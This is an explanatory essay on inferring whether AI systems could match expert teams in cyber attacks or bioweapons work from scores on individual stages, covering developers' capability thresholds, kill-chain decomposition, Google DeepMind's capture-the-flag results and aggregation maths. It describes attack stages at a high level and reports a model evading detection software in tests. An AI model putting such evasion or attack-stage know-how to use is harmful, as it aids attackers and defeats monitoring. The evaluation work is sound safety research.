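# Measuring team-level AI capability from scores on individual skills

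## What it means to match an expert team

Team-level capability is an AI system's ability to match, replace or strengthen an expert team, meaning several specialists who divide the work, coordinate it and check one another. AI companies study it mainly for safety reasons. Some of the harms that worry them most, such as a destructive attack on a computer network or the development of a biological weapon, take a long time and require many kinds of skill. An AI system that supplied those skills could make such projects feasible for people who could never have assembled the team. Evaluators rarely test a system on a whole project from beginning to end. They usually divide the project into stages, score the system on each one and infer from those scores how it would do on the whole project.

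This reasoning matters in practice because large developers publish frontier AI frameworks, documents that describe how they intend to manage severe risks from their most advanced models. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which describe an ability that calls for closer study or stronger safeguards once a model has it. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum compared the cyber thresholds of its members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that capability thresholds were the most common kind. A threshold on computing power is easier to measure but is a poorer guide to danger. A threshold on risk itself would be the most direct, but nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

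### Why thresholds name an actor

The same assistance changes the prospects of a novice, a single expert, an expert team and a state programme by very different amounts, so a threshold often specifies who receives the help. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), reported on a roundtable of more than 50 specialists who described two dangers. General-purpose language models may lower the barriers for many users, and specialised biological design tools may expand what already sophisticated actors can attempt. Helping novices mainly increases the number of possible attackers, while helping a capable team mainly increases the damage that one attacker could do.

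The choice of actor also determines how strong the defences have to be. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends safeguards that hold against individuals and relatively small teams. These include precautions against opportunistic theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let anyone run the model outside the company's control. For novel weapons, it recommends protection that even well-funded, well-staffed groups would be unlikely to defeat, with security roughly at SL4, a high level on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

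Several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) that the company had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Despite this evidence of skilled adversaries, cyber thresholds concentrate on people with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum found that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may gain less from the tools at first but could do the greatest harm. Microsoft is an exception, because its Critical level includes a model that enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to develop and carry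 out novel strategies against hardened targets.

### The current wording

Anthropic labels two levels of chemical and biological capability CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist. The corresponding threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

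CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. The system must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to developing them. A well-resourced team could then complete work that would otherwise require "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to the policy's notes, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes, and the small number of specialists might be hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later models do not raise the baseline.

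This wording is recent. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes (Anthropic, 2026). A complete rewrite followed in February 2026, and on May 26 the company introduced the focus on scarce expertise, saying that it wanted to track the threat of concern more closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the previous text had covered significant help to threat actors in general and that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. He is right that it is harder to reach, because a model that replaces a world-leading specialist helps the team significantly, but a model can help significantly without replacing anyone. Whether the change leaves out an important danger depends on whether a shortage of such specialists is what holds these programmes back.

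None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is specific to cyber attacks, an omission that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called odd. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does have cyber thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum gives their wording as of January 2026. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which it could do by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in a real operation. A model reaches Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it finds and develops working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened critical systems, or if it devises and executes novel attacks from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

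OpenAI does not mention a team here, but an attacker might assemble one to complete an operation against a hardened target. The wording also lets a model reach either level through exceptional ability at finding and exploiting flaws alone, in which case the evaluator does not have to infer anything about the rest of an attack.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes a third approach. Its cyber threshold, again as the Forum recorded it in January 2026, is enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the increase in what people achieve with an AI system's help. The threshold specifies the size of the harm but not who would cause it, so an evaluator has to decide whether the extra harm would come from many novices or a few strong teams.

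### Helping a team, replacing a member, doing the whole job

These thresholds reflect three claims that need separate evidence but that people often conflate when discussing "expert-level" AI. The claims are that the system helps a team, that it replaces one member, and, most ambitiously, that it does the whole team's work.

To show that a system helps, an evaluator compares people who have it with similar people who do not. In the controlled trials that the Frontier Model Forum describes, researchers ideally assign participants to the two groups at random and let the comparison group use ordinary resources such as search engines. To support a claim about teams, they would have to assign and compare whole teams, because help that a lone novice needs may add nothing to a group that already includes the relevant specialist. They would also have to decide what to measure, because a trial that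 recorded only whether participants finished could miss a large effect on how quickly they did. For example, Anthropic judged in a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's test results) that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people otherwise unable to develop chemical or biological weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people with existing expertise.

Replacement requires a different comparison, between a team that includes the specialist and a team that has the AI system in the specialist's place, with the same money, time and remaining staff. If the second team does as well, the system has filled the role. No responsible evaluator could run that experiment on a real weapon, so the evidence for CB-2 is indirect. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, reports that Anthropic relied mostly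 on sessions in which people probed the model for strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Those are sensible criteria, since a leading specialist presumably contributes judgement about what to try as well as answers to technical questions. But the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The difference between helping an expert team and replacing one has already affected a published judgement. In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that the model fell short of CB-2.

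The natural evidence that a system matches a whole team is complete runs in which it starts where the team would start, works without specialists stepping in to help, and reaches the goal about as often as a real team does. The comparison should also include cost. Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate "the work of large, top-tier teams" of researchers. One way for models to meet it is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

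The other way to meet that threshold is based on the overall rate of AI progress rather than on tests of individual skills. Anthropic would check whether that rate had doubled, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant AI contributions. It would then ask whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. In the company's example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold increase in effective scale would have to bring an 81-fold increase, equal to two normal years of progress (9 × 9). This approach measures the result of the organisation's work directly, but the cause of a speed-up is hard to establish because extra staff or computing power could also produce one.

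Showing that a system can replace any one member of an expert team does not show that it can replace the whole team. When the system replaces one person, the others are still there to notice and repair mistakes, but once it has replaced everyone, only its own checks can catch its errors.

### The cyber kill chain and the weapons pathway

A kill chain is the sequence of steps that an attacker must take to develop and carry out a cyber attack. Published versions include the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin and ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques from the research organisation MITRE. In outline, the attacker gathers information about a target, finds a weakness, gains entry, extends that access through the network and pursues a final objective such as theft or disruption. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers map these steps and look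 for the ones that most obstruct attackers, since AI assistance would matter most there. A team may divide the steps among different people, but all the steps involve the same target and must avoid detection.

The weapons pathway is the corresponding sequence for a chemical or biological weapon, from intention to a usable weapon and its deployment. Anthropic lists design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination as parts of the work on a novel weapon, where relevant. Unlike most of a cyber attack, this work has to succeed in the physical world. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable stressed that results depend on equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work and cannot easily write down. A plausible technical answer from a model therefore does not ensure a reliable result in the laboratory.

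A component score is a system's result on a test of one skill or stage, such as the percentage of questions it answered correctly, its rate of successful attempts or a grade from an expert. End-to-end success means completing the whole undertaking from its real starting point. A capture-the-flag exercise, in which an AI agent must solve a defined security problem in an isolated environment, normally yields a component score. A cyber range, a simulated network on which an agent must carry out several steps in succession, comes closer to measuring end-to-end success. But the agent may face no defenders there, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so completing the range may not show that it could complete a real attack.

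### From expert scores to an expert team

An evaluator may infer that a system can do what an expert team does because it scores at expert level on every stage of the work. To see where this inference is weak, suppose the work has *n* stages. Let *s*ᵢ be the system's component score on stage *i*, and *e*ᵢ the score of the team's specialists on the same stage. Let *S* and *E* be the end-to-end success rates of the system and the team. The evaluator observes that *s*ᵢ ≥ *e*ᵢ for every stage and concludes that *S* ≥ *E*.

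The conclusion follows if the same function *f* turns stage scores into end-to-end success for both the AI system and the expert team, so that *S* = *f*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) and *E* = *f*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), and if raising a stage score never lowers end-to-end success. These conditions require four assumptions.

1. The stages cover the whole undertaking. If the team also has to obtain equipment or avoid detection, and no test includes that work, the system could fail there despite excellent scores elsewhere. A list of convenient tests may omit exactly the parts that are hardest to turn into a test.

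2. The scores are valid, for the system and for the experts. A model may do well on a security challenge because its training data contained the solution. It may also do badly because the evaluator gave it too little to work with: on one biological sequence-design task, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimated that human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model. The human baseline needs the same care. A team can give each stage to its best-qualified member, so a comparison with the average professional sets *e*ᵢ too low.

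3. The combining rule is correct. If the system really does equal the experts on every stage, an average, a minimum and a product all lead to the same verdict, because none of them falls when a stage score rises. The choice becomes important when the system is ahead on some stages and behind on others, or when the evaluator wants an actual probability of success. The rule may also differ between the two sides, for instance if the team can salvage its work after a failure and the system has to begin again. Nor is there an agreed rule for threshold decisions. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider how capabilities interact, but finds it still unclear which combination of evidence is sufficient.

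4. Coordination makes no separate contribution. The function *f* takes only stage scores as inputs. If specialists achieve more together because they catch one another's errors or change the plan when an early result disappoints, the gain raises *E* without appearing in any *e*ᵢ. The system could then equal every specialist on every test and still fall short of the team.

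## Dividing a cyber attack or weapons pathway into scored stages

Letting an AI system attempt a cyber attack or a weapons programme would be the most direct test of whether it could carry one out. With a biological weapon, that would be a crime and could kill people. With a cyber attack, the evaluator can build a practice network, but a realistic one is expensive, and attacking other people's networks without permission is illegal. Complete runs also reveal little about systems that can't finish. If an attack has ten steps, a model that fails at the second and one that fails at the ninth both score zero, so a developer who relied on complete runs would get no warning until a system was almost able to finish.

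Tests of single stages show progress much earlier than tests of the whole project. They are also easy to repeat, and they let the evaluator keep the dangerous parts of the project separate. How the evaluator divides the project largely determines whether the scores can support a conclusion about the whole.

### From a scenario to a set of tests

Dividing an attack into stages begins with a scenario that specifies who attacks, what they want and how much damage would follow. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to start from the most severe outcomes, using past attacks such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm as precedents, and to list the tools, skills and resources the attacker needs. Developers have to choose the attacker first, because that choice determines which stages are hard.

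Next, the evaluator lists the stages, usually by adapting a published kill chain, and looks for the bottleneck, the stage whose improvement would raise end-to-end success most. Helping an attacker with a stage they would have managed anyway changes little. The Forum recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test for capabilities that specialists believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. For cyber attacks it suggests testing five: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware (malicious software), gaining wider access inside a system, and carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target without human help. These overlap, because the whole attack may involve the other four. A system that failed only the whole attack would be much less worrying than one that failed only one of the others.

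The evaluator then builds a test for each chosen stage and sets a human reference score. Ideally specialists take the same test, but their time is expensive, so evaluators often use an expert's estimate of the task's difficulty instead. For a claim about uplift, the reference point is the actor's performance without AI. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes such exercises for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Experts worked through scenarios one stage at a time. At each stage, they had a short summary of the answer that the internet alone would provide, and they tried to get something more useful from the model. This comparison shows what the model adds to a web search, but a model could beat the web at every stage and still know much less than a specialist.

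### Google DeepMind's cyber framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a detailed example of this procedure. It argues that defenders cannot act on the scores from existing tests. If a model does well on a reverse-engineering challenge, a company still does not know which of its defences to strengthen. The researchers proposed measuring how far AI could lower the attacker's costs at each stage of an attack. They compared this to the way economists measure inflation, with the cost of a representative basket of attacks in place of the price of a representative basket of goods.

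To fill the basket they used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real cyber attacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, along with incident databases and advice from security experts. They chose types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They count seven types, of which the main text describes six:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving an attacker access
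- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks

The records keep the basket close to real practice. But they reflect what attackers tried with the models of the time, so they are a poor guide to stages where AI was not yet useful. Selecting attacks that AI was likely to help with partly makes up for this, though it relies on the researchers' forecasts.

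For each type of attack, Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the stages that were most demanding for human attackers, judging by the time, labour and specialist knowledge required and by how hard the attack was to repeat against many targets. In a zero-day attack, for example, they identified five bottlenecks: finding the unknown flaw, building a reliable exploit, using it before the software's makers fix the flaw, keeping it secret, and choosing targets.

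Google later described how it had estimated such costs. It studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into the seven stages of the Lockheed Martin kill chain: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing the malicious code), delivery (getting the code to the target), exploitation (triggering it), installation (establishing a lasting presence), command and control (controlling that presence remotely), and actions on objectives (pursuing the final goal). One or two experts per case estimated what each stage had cost and what proportion of it AI could foreseeably automate.

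Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, including 50 on exploit development and 10 on reconnaissance. Automating half of the exploit development saves 25 days, while automating all of the reconnaissance saves only 10. Weighting stages by the work they require therefore keeps an evaluator from giving too much importance to a high score on a stage that already took little work.

However, the most expensive stage may not be the one where most attacks fail. If a stage takes half of the attacker's budget but almost always works, AI assistance there would make attacks cheaper, and probably more frequent, without making each attempt more likely to succeed. Most attempts may fail at a cheap stage, such as persuading one employee to open a file. Cost is a sensible measure for Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns expected harm across many possible attacks, but it is a weaker guide to whether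 a system could match an expert team against one difficult target. The cost estimates are also likely to be rough, because only one or two experts contributed to each case.

### The 50 challenges and their results

Rodriguez and colleagues worked with outside organisations to create 50 new capture-the-flag challenges. They avoided public challenges because a model might have seen the solutions in training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. Others required it to complete an operation without setting off detection software, or to reach a broader goal in a simulated network. Experts rated the difficulty of each challenge, from "strawman" tasks, which only checked that the model could follow simple instructions, to tasks that could challenge experienced practitioners. These ratings served as the human reference. The model could issue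 at most 30 commands in each attempt.

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. According to one version of the paper, the model solved 12 challenges: both strawman challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The researchers also reported results for four groups of skills, which do not correspond exactly to the seven stages of the kill chain.

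| Skill group | What the challenges involved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security | Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Malware development | Creating malicious programs | 30% |
| Information gathering | Researching targets and exploring networks | 11.11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | Turning flaws into working exploits | 6.25% |

These percentages come from small numbers of challenges. The smallest sets that could produce 6.25% and 11.11% are 16 and nine challenges, with one solved in each, so one more success might have doubled either figure. The totals are also slightly inconsistent. If each challenge belonged to only one group, the percentages would imply 10 or 11 solved challenges instead of 12, and a table of successes includes a hard evasion challenge although the totals show none. These discrepancies are too small to affect the researchers' main conclusion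 that the model could neither carry out an end-to-end attack nor significantly assist with a high-impact one.

The differences between skills are harder to interpret. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the high score for operational security partly to the shortness of the tasks. The model often made small mistakes in the wording of commands, and longer tasks gave it more chances to make them. Some of the gap between 40% and 6.25% may therefore reflect the length of the tests rather than the difficulty of the stages they represent.

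The evasion challenges also show how much a score can depend on information the evaluator supplies. The model searched a large file system undetected in 50% of attempts when it could see exactly how the detection software worked, and in 5% when it could not. A real intruder often would not have this information, so the 50% figure could greatly overstate how well the model would do in a real attack.

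These results now mainly illustrate the method, because newer models do far better on such tests. By November 2025, Google had reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of a benchmark that grew out of this framework, but none of the 13 challenges in the second version from end to end. Google concluded that the model had reached an early-warning level but not the cyber threshold itself. The newer challenges may require longer sequences of work, or their individual steps may be harder. The two totals therefore do not show whether the model failed because it could not link the stages together.

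### Stages of a biological pathway

Published divisions of the biological pathway are more general. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) use a sequence from Sandberg and Nelson (2020). Someone forms a harmful or misguided intention, develops it into a biological idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, and uses the data to create a living agent. They then grow and test the agent before dispersing it. Anthropic's list for novel weapons covers only the technical work, starting at design, and separates formulation from dissemination.

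Neither list has a separate stage for obtaining materials, equipment and money, or for avoiding the authorities. Which stages are hard also depends on the scenario. According to an assessment by the US National Academies, which Peppin and colleagues adapted, creating a new pathogen would take a well-resourced team with deep expertise in several technologies. An evaluator who chose tests with a small group and a known agent in mind could therefore miss the stages that matter most for such a team.

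Developers have a good reason to keep their public lists general, since a detailed list with a score beside each stage could help someone plan a weapon. But general lists also make it hard for outsiders to check whether a developer's tests cover the important stages.

### Choices about stages and tests

Dividing a pathway into a few long stages makes each test resemble the real work, because the test includes the transitions between smaller steps. Weak systems will fail every long stage, though, just as they fail complete runs. Using many short stages shows more precisely where a system goes wrong, but it also creates more hand-offs, where the result of one stage has to become the starting point of the next.

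These hand-offs are easy to leave untested. For example, reconnaissance may turn up dozens of possible weaknesses, and the attacker has to judge which one to pursue. If the reconnaissance test ends with the list and the exploitation test begins with a single known flaw, a system can pass both without making that judgement. Google DeepMind's network simulations address part of this problem, since success usually requires several skills together. However, Rodriguez and colleagues' table of nine successes includes only one simulation, an easy reconnaissance task.

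The evaluator also has to decide where each test starts. An isolated test has no connection to earlier stages, which makes it easy to build and reuse. A test can instead start from a prepared state, set up to look as if the AI had already completed the earlier stages. In a cyber test, this might be a simulated network in which the AI already controls one computer.

Prepared states are better for estimating a stage's conditional success rate, which is how often it succeeds when the earlier stages have succeeded. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the prepared state resembles the one the agent would have produced itself. An agent that broke into the computer on its own might have set off an alarm or missed a password it will need later, and a state prepared by the evaluator is less likely to have these problems. Recording how far an agent gets in complete runs avoids this mismatch,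 but it produces few observations of the later stages if most runs end early.

The choice between questions and practical tasks depends mainly on the field. Questions are cheap, safe and easy to grade, which is why they are important in biology. Google treats a low score on its multiple-choice tests as an indirect sign that a model is less likely to be able to help cause harm, but describes the knowledge they cover as "necessary, but not sufficient" for doing so. Practical tasks show whether a system can act on what it knows. In biology, that may require a laboratory trial with human participants. In cybersecurity, an agent can attempt many practical tasks on an ordinary computer, so it is hard to justify measuring a cyber skill with questions alone.

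Finally, the evaluator can assume a fixed order of stages or allow several routes. A fixed order makes the scores easier to interpret, but real attackers take whatever route works, and one who cannot exploit a flaw may steal a password instead. Rodriguez and colleagues limited their exploitation challenges to a single service, machine, protocol or application, partly to exclude solutions of that kind. This is a reasonable way to measure exploitation alone, but a low score does not show that an attacker would be unable to get in. If a system could succeed in 10% of attempts to enter by exploiting a flaw and 50% of attempts to enter with stolen passwords, an evaluator who tested only exploitation would describe entry as a serious barrier, even though the system could get in at least half the time.

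Planning and target selection are particularly easy to leave out because most tests begin by giving the system a goal. Rodriguez and colleagues identify target selection as a bottleneck in zero-day attacks, yet they gave the model an attacker's goal and details of the environment in every challenge. None of the 32 representative challenges they list is about choosing a target. The list also has no test of persuasion, the step on which a phishing attack is most likely to depend, and all four challenges under "delivery" are technical. These gaps are hard to notice because the list has entries for all seven stages of the kill chain.

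### Peppin and colleagues' critique of biological tests

Even well-designed tests are of limited use if the evaluator misunderstands how AI would contribute to harm. Peppin and colleagues argue that assessing biological risk requires both a sound threat model, meaning an account of how a particular kind of AI model would increase the risk, and a robust method of testing it. They reviewed the published research on models from 2023 and 2024 and found much of it speculative or limited in its methods.

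Much of that research assumed that language models would increase the danger by giving people access to information. Some studies therefore examined how well participants could plan an attack with a model's help. In an early study by Soice and colleagues, small groups of students used language models, but no comparison group used the internet alone. RAND later ran a study with 45 participants and OpenAI ran one with 100. Both included this comparison, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Studies of that size could easily miss a moderate effect, so these results are weak evidence that there was none.

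All of these studies tested only an early stage, and a larger sample would not have fixed this more basic problem. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected access to information with success at later stages. They raise a similar objection to studies of specialised AI tools for biological design, since a dangerous design does no harm until someone makes it in a laboratory and it works. They recommend that researchers study the whole chain and concentrate on models built or adapted for biology instead of all general-purpose models.

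Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but in 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Mythos 5 is a general-purpose model, so their advice to concentrate on specialised models now looks too narrow. But their objection to the tests does not depend on how capable the models are. A higher score on biology questions does not show whether someone using the model could complete the later stages.

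The best defense of partial tests is that they can locate barriers even if they cannot predict end-to-end success. A system that fails an unavoidable stage in a well-run test probably could not complete the pathway by itself, however well it does on the other stages. If a later system passes the same test, the evaluator learns which barrier may have weakened. In cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to concentrate their safeguards on such barriers.

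This reply is convincing for a system working alone but less so for one that assists a team. A model that fails at laboratory work could still make a weapons project possible if the team had skilled laboratory staff and lacked only a designer. The evaluator would have to know which skills the team already had before treating the model's failure as reassuring. Partial tests also reveal barriers only at the stages they cover. An evaluator needs at least a rough account of the whole chain to know which tests are worth running, and Peppin and colleagues found that such an account was missing.

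## Combining stage scores by average, minimum or product

Once an evaluator has a success rate for each stage, they have to combine the rates into an estimate of end-to-end success. The simplest ways are to take the average, the minimum or the product, and these can give very different estimates for the same system.

Suppose a project has five required stages, and an AI system succeeds at them 90%, 90%, 80%, 90% and 30% of the time. The table shows the result of each rule for these rates, and for the rates the system would have if it improved at one stage.

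| Rule | Original rates | Last rate raised from 0.3 to 0.9 | First rate raised from 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.194 |

The average suggests that the system would succeed about three times in four, while the product suggests about one in six. The rules also measure progress differently. If the system became perfect at the first stage, the product would rise by 11% and the minimum would stay the same. The last stage is the bottleneck, since raising its rate to 0.9 would triple the product.

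### The average

With five stages, adding ten points to any one stage's score raises the average by two, so a high score in one stage makes up for a low score in another. A system with perfect scores on four stages and zero on the fifth would average 0.80, although it could never finish the task.

The average is the chance of success on one stage picked at random. Averaging also suits cases where contributions add up, as days of saved work do in Google DeepMind's estimates of attackers' costs. But if every stage is necessary, the average does not give the attack's success rate.

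Another weakness of the average is that it depends on how many easy stages the evaluator lists. Adding five stages that the system always passes would raise the average from 0.76 to 0.88, even though neither the system nor the work had changed.

### The product

The product comes from counting the attempts that survive each stage. Of 1,000 attempts at the example, 900 pass the first stage. If 90% of those pass the second, 810 remain, and the later stages leave 648, then 583, then 175. In general, if *c*ᵢ is the conditional success rate of stage *i*, end-to-end success is

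*S* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

This is the chain rule of probability. It is exact however strongly the stages affect one another, because each *c*ᵢ is calculated only from the attempts that reached stage *i*.

Evaluators seldom have all the conditional rates. More often they have tested each stage separately, and the multiplicative model uses those separate rates, *s*ᵢ, instead. This is generally safe only if the stages are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. Without independence, the substitution would still work if each separate rate happened to equal the conditional one.

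The product of several stage success rates can be low even when each rate is high. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes an AI agent that buys goods for a company in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time, and at 80% per step this falls to 26%.

An advantage of the product is that it does not depend on where the evaluator divides the stages. Suppose the evaluator splits the last stage of the example into two parts, with conditional rates of 0.5 and 0.6. The product is still 0.175, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but the minimum rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the average rises slightly. A developer could make a system look more or less capable on the minimum or the average just by redrawing the stages.

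### Kremer's O-ring model

Economists have used the same formula to describe teams. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component, the O-rings, malfunctioned at a low temperature. In his model a firm carries out *n* tasks. A worker's skill, *q*, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after that worker has done one task. Expected output is

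*E*(*y*) = *k*ᵅ × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*

Here *k* is the firm's capital, α determines how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Kremer assumed that workers make their mistakes independently.

A *q* of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product one time in 20, or one who always reduces its value by 5%. Multiplying the *q*s gives a probability of success only if every worker either does the task perfectly or ruins the product. The same applies to AI tests that give partial credit. If the five scores in the example were quality grades, 0.175 would be the share of the value that remained, not how often the system finished the job.

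Small differences in skill become large differences in output. Over ten tasks, workers with a *q* of 0.95 retain about 60% of the product's value, while workers with a *q* of 0.90 retain about 35%. Small measurement errors compound in the same way. If an evaluator measured every rate in the five-stage example at 10% below its true value, the result of multiplying them would be 41% too low.

Another consequence is that improving one stage helps more when the other stages are strong. Suppose an AI system raises its user's success rate at the last stage from 0.3 to 0.9. An expert team with the other four rates in the example would go from a 17% chance of success to 52%. A novice with a rate of 0.3 at every stage would go from 0.2% to 0.7%. Both chances triple, but the team gains 35 percentage points and the novice gains about half a point. A trial that recorded only how many novices completed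 every stage would almost certainly miss this uplift, even though it could be decisive for a team.

Kremer also assumed that a firm cannot replace one good worker, such as a chef, with several mediocre ones. This assumption is less realistic for AI systems, which can often make many cheap attempts at the same task. If someone can tell which attempt succeeded, many attempts by a weaker system can partly substitute for a better system.

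### Stages that succeed or fail together

Real stages are often dependent because the same target, plan or misunderstanding affects several of them. Suppose half of the targets are poorly defended, and a system passes each of five stages against them 90% of the time. Against the other half, it passes each stage 50% of the time. An evaluator who tested each stage separately on an even mix of targets would find a pass rate of 70% for each, and the product would be 17%. But the system would succeed against 59% of the poorly defended targets and 3% of the others, or 31% overall, which is nearly twice the product.

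A test that starts from a prepared state does not automatically fix this. In the same example, 91% of the attempts that get through four stages are against weak targets, so the conditional success rate at the fifth stage is about 87%. An evaluator who prepared states on an ordinary mixture of targets would still measure 70%. The prepared states have to reflect both what the system would have done so far and which attempts would have survived.

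Ding and Wang give the general formula for this kind of dependence. It takes the product separately for each hidden condition, such as the kind of target, and averages the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Positive dependence can make the chain's chance of success much higher than the simple product, but that chance still falls towards zero as the chain grows unless every step is certain to work in some share of cases.

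Dependence between stages can also make the simple product of stage scores too high. An agent allowed a fixed number of commands might do well at reconnaissance only when it uses most of them, leaving too few for the later stages. It could do reasonably well on each stage when tested separately but rarely complete them all in one attempt.

This problem remains even if every stage estimate is calibrated, meaning that events given a 50% chance happen half the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, showed this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so an estimate of one half for each is perfectly calibrated. The product is one quarter, but the agent succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds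 only on heads and the second only on tails, the estimates are still perfectly calibrated and the product is still one quarter, but the agent never succeeds.

For two stages, the correction depends on the correlation *r* between their results:

*S* = *s*₁*s*₂ + *r* × √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)*s*₂(1 − *s*₂))

In the coin example the square root equals one quarter, so a correlation of 1 gives a success rate of one half and a correlation of −1 gives zero. With more than two stages, the correlations between pairs are not enough to fix the answer. What matters at each stage is the correlation between its success and the success of everything before it. If *R* is the chance that all earlier stages succeed, Lin and colleagues' result for stage *i* is

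*c*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ = *r* × √(*s*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)) × √((1 − *R*) / *R*)

The last factor grows as *R* falls, so even a weak correlation can have a large effect late in a long task. For a stage with a separate rate of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.1, the conditional rate is 0.93 if half of all attempts reach the stage and 0.99 if only a tenth do.

When these correlations are positive or zero, the product of accurately measured separate rates is never too high. Lin and colleagues point out that positive dependence alone therefore cannot explain a large overestimate. There must be another cause, such as stage tests that were easier than the real stages.

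The coin example also depends on what counts as passing a stage. If the first stage reaches its own goal but guarantees that the second will fail, a test of the first stage alone would record a success. An evaluator could count a stage as passed only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards. Under that definition, an attempt that passes every stage has succeeded, and the case in which success was impossible no longer gets misleadingly good scores. But the evaluator then has to judge whether success is still possible after each stage, which may be almost as hard as predicting end-to-end success.

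### The minimum

Even without knowing how the stages depend on one another, an evaluator can tell that the end-to-end success rate is at most the lowest stage rate, because a system can't complete all the stages more often than it completes the hardest one. This assumes one attempt along one route, and stage rates that are accurate for the same set of targets.

For the lower limit, suppose that the failures overlap as little as possible. Stage *i* fails in a share 1 − *s*ᵢ of attempts. If no two stages ever fail in the same attempt, the share of attempts with a failure somewhere is the sum of those shares. Success is therefore at least one minus that sum, or zero if the sum is greater than one:

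max(0, *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ − *n* + 1) ≤ *S* ≤ min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

Mathematicians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. In the five-stage example, the failure rates add up to 1.2, so end-to-end success could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30. If the last stage's success rate were 0.9, the range would be 0.40 to 0.80, which includes the estimate of 0.525 that assumes the stages are independent.

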